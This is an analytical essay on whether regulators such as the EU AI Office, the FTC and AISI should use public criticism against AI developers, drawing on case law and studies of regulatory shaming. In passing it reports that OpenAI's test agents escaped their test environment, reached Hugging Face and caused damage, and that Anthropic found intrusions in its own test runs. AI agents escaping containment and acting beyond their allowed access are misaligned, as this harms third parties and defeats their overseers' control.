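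The FTC, which usually keeps its investigations confidential, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents on 14 October. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin and the Euronews article appeared the same day. A reader who saw both stories could easily have concluded that two authorities had opened the same kind of proceeding, but only the FTC had confirmed an investigation.

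The FTC can also demand answers without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used a power meant for studying an industry to order seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions. These orders resemble the AI Office's August letters more than the October demands do.

### Did the questions change anything?

The AI Office's letters can't have caused either company's main safety changes of the summer, because the changes came first. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in mid-August, about a week before the letters went out. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's incident, and found the three intrusions it disclosed at the end of July. Both companies knew that enforcement would begin on 2 August, so they may have acted partly because they expected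 questions, but the attack itself is enough to explain the changes.

An earlier American case has the same difficulty. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. Three days after the announcement, in September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the safety of young users, and OpenAI introduced the controls later that month. Someone who knew only the dates of the letter and the launch could mistake the controls for a response to the letter.

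A regulator's influence is easier to show when a company makes the changes the regulator listed by the deadline it set. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. In April the authority listed its demands, including clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. OpenAI made the main changes and restored the service before the deadline at the end of the month. But the authority's order was binding, so the case is weak evidence of what criticism alone can do.

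There is no good public evidence that either company lost customers or delayed a release because of the AI Office's requests. Anthropic published its filing for a share offering on 26 October, twelve days after the Euronews report and the FTC's demands. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors about "disproportionate regulatory action", so its lawyers considered the risk serious enough to disclose. The company might have filed earlier or hoped for a higher price without the public scrutiny, but outsiders cannot tell.

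Researchers have measured the effect of official publicity better in other industries. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied the American workplace safety agency, which issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, typically $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cut-off had behaved similarly, so any later difference between them probably came from the publicity. Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres of a publicised employer. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

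Those neighbours knew which rules inspectors would check and could fix a missing guardrail in an afternoon, but an AI developer that reads about a rival's escaped agents may not know how to prevent the same thing. Another difference is that Johnson's study is about findings after an inspection, whereas the AI Office had said publicly only that it was asking questions.

John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) that when British regulators announced penalties against listed companies, the companies lost market value equal to almost nine times what they had to pay, on top of the payment itself. Share prices barely fell when the misconduct had hurt only third parties rather than customers or investors.

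This weakens the case for relying on publicity to control catastrophic risks from AI. Hugging Face was a third party to OpenAI's tests, and the victims of a biological attack would also be third parties. The market would probably react strongly if a regulator criticised a developer for leaking its customers' data, but it might react weakly to a more important warning about safeguards against weapons.

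### What European officials may say

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep confidential much of what it obtains under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. It also protects public security and the conduct of official proceedings. The AI Office could therefore publish its general questions more easily than a developer's answers. It could hardly quote an unpublished framework to explain a criticism, so outsiders may hear an official's conclusion without the evidence for it.

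Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to send a model provider its preliminary findings and give the provider an opportunity to be heard before fining it. A regulator can criticise a company in a speech without doing either. This makes the criticism quicker than a fine but less reliable, since the company has had no chance to point out a mistake.

European courts also limit what officials may imply. In *Franchet and Byk v Commission* (2008), two senior officials at the EU's statistics office sued after EU anti-fraud investigators sent allegations about them to national prosecutors and details reached the press. The court ordered the Commission to pay them €56,000. Investigators had not properly heard the two men before passing on the allegations, and the public had been led to believe they were guilty before any court had judged them. The court held that an authority may inform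 the public about an investigation, but must do so with discretion and must not encourage people to think that someone is guilty.

The presumption of innocence also protects companies facing fines under EU competition law, and very probably AI developers facing fines under the AI Act. *Pergan v Commission* (2007) shows how this can restrict what a regulator publishes. The Commission wanted to publish a decision that described Pergan as a participant in a chemicals cartel, although it had not held the company liable. Pergan could not challenge the description in court because the decision was not addressed to it, and the judges stopped the Commission from publishing those passages.

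Virkkunen's statements appear to stay within these limits. She criticised the industry in general, and when she named OpenAI and Anthropic, she said that officials lacked the full picture. Her statement that agents had escaped and caused damage repeated what the companies had admitted. Saying that OpenAI had broken the Act would have been much riskier.

A fine may stand even if officials improperly disclose it in advance. European Commission officials told the press about a planned fine against Volkswagen before the Commission had adopted it. In *Volkswagen v Commission* (2000), the court criticised the leak but did not annul the decision on that ground, because there was no evidence that the Commission would have decided differently without the leak.

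### Weaker protection in America

The US Constitution protects reputation much less. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis's name and photograph. Davis had been arrested once for shoplifting but not convicted, and a judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. The Supreme Court held that harm to reputation alone does not deprive anyone of "liberty" or "property", so the Constitution did not entitle Davis to a hearing. He would have needed to show that the state had also changed his legal rights or status, a test that lawyers call "stigma plus".

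A developer that lost customers after a critical CAISI report would have the same problem. It would have a better argument if the government also barred it from federal contracts because of the report. Ordinary administrative law may not help either. In *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988), manufacturers challenged an official guide that recommended only the most protective kinds of respirator for asbestos work, although the government had certified others. A federal appeals court held that it could not review the guide because the guide did not change anyone's legal obligations.

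American courts are stricter about officials who seem to prejudge a pending case. The FTC was still hearing a case about a finishing school's advertisements when its chairman mocked similar advertisements in a speech. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), an appeals court threw out the FTC's order and told it to reconsider the case without him. An agency head who criticises an AI company in public may therefore weaken a case the agency later brings against it.

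### Should regulators use publicity as a sanction?

In *Regulatory Shaming* (2019), the legal scholar Sharon Yadin argues for regulatory shaming, in which an agency publishes negative information about a company to change its behaviour. She argues that publicity is cheap and fast, and that an agency can use it when its formal penalties are too small or politicians will not let it impose them. She also argues that much of the moral objection to shaming concerns human dignity, which a corporation does not have.

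The argument is appealing for frontier AI. A $1 million penalty in California would be trivial to OpenAI, but a credible official report that its safeguards had failed might affect hiring, sales and a share offering. AISI cannot impose penalties, so publication is almost the only pressure it can apply.

Ernest Gellhorn warned in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973) that publicity can punish a company before anyone has heard its defence, and that a later correction seldom repairs the harm. The standard example is from November 1959, when the American health secretary announced that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Sales collapsed just before Thanksgiving, even for growers whose berries were clean, and the government later paid growers millions of dollars in compensation.

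Gellhorn accepted that officials must sometimes warn people at once, but he wanted agencies to adopt written rules for doing so. A federal advisory body recommended such rules the same year, advising agencies to give the company notice where practicable, minimise publicity about unfinished investigations and correct mistakes. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011), Nathan Cortez found that few agencies had adopted such standards and that courts still offered little help. By then, an agency's accusation could spread worldwide within minutes and would remain in search results for years.

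Gellhorn's worry about error still applies despite Yadin's point about dignity, because wrongly accusing a company harms its employees and customers, and the public is worse off if people leave a careful developer for a careless one. Publicity is also hard to adjust. The Commission can set a fine at 1% of turnover and a court can reduce it, but neither can control how many customers leave after a speech.

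A further problem with AI is that regulators still need developers to be candid. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in July before they were required to. If early disclosure brings a company worse press than silence would, its lawyers will advise it to report only what the law requires and to investigate no more than it must. The threat of a fine for concealment reduces this danger, but does little about incidents the company never looked for.

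Criticism may even make a developer's model more attractive to buyers. In her interview with Deutsche Presse-Agentur, Virkkunen suggested that the industry's own warnings about human extinction could be part of its marketing. An official who calls a model dangerously powerful may similarly persuade some buyers that it is the best on the market. Officials can avoid most of this effect by naming the specific fault, for example that a company did not notice for two days that its agents had left the test environment, because few buyers would be impressed by that.

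Publicity is therefore most justified when a regulator has verified a specific fault, the company has had a chance to reply, and people can act on the information. An urgent danger can justify publishing before the company replies. The AI Office's August letters met none of these conditions, and the Office was right not to present them as criticism. It could still have prevented some of the misreading by adding a sentence explaining that a request does not mean officials suspect a breach. It could also announce when it has finished questioning a company, because otherwise "EU investigates" headlines will stay online long after officials have read the answers and turned to other work.
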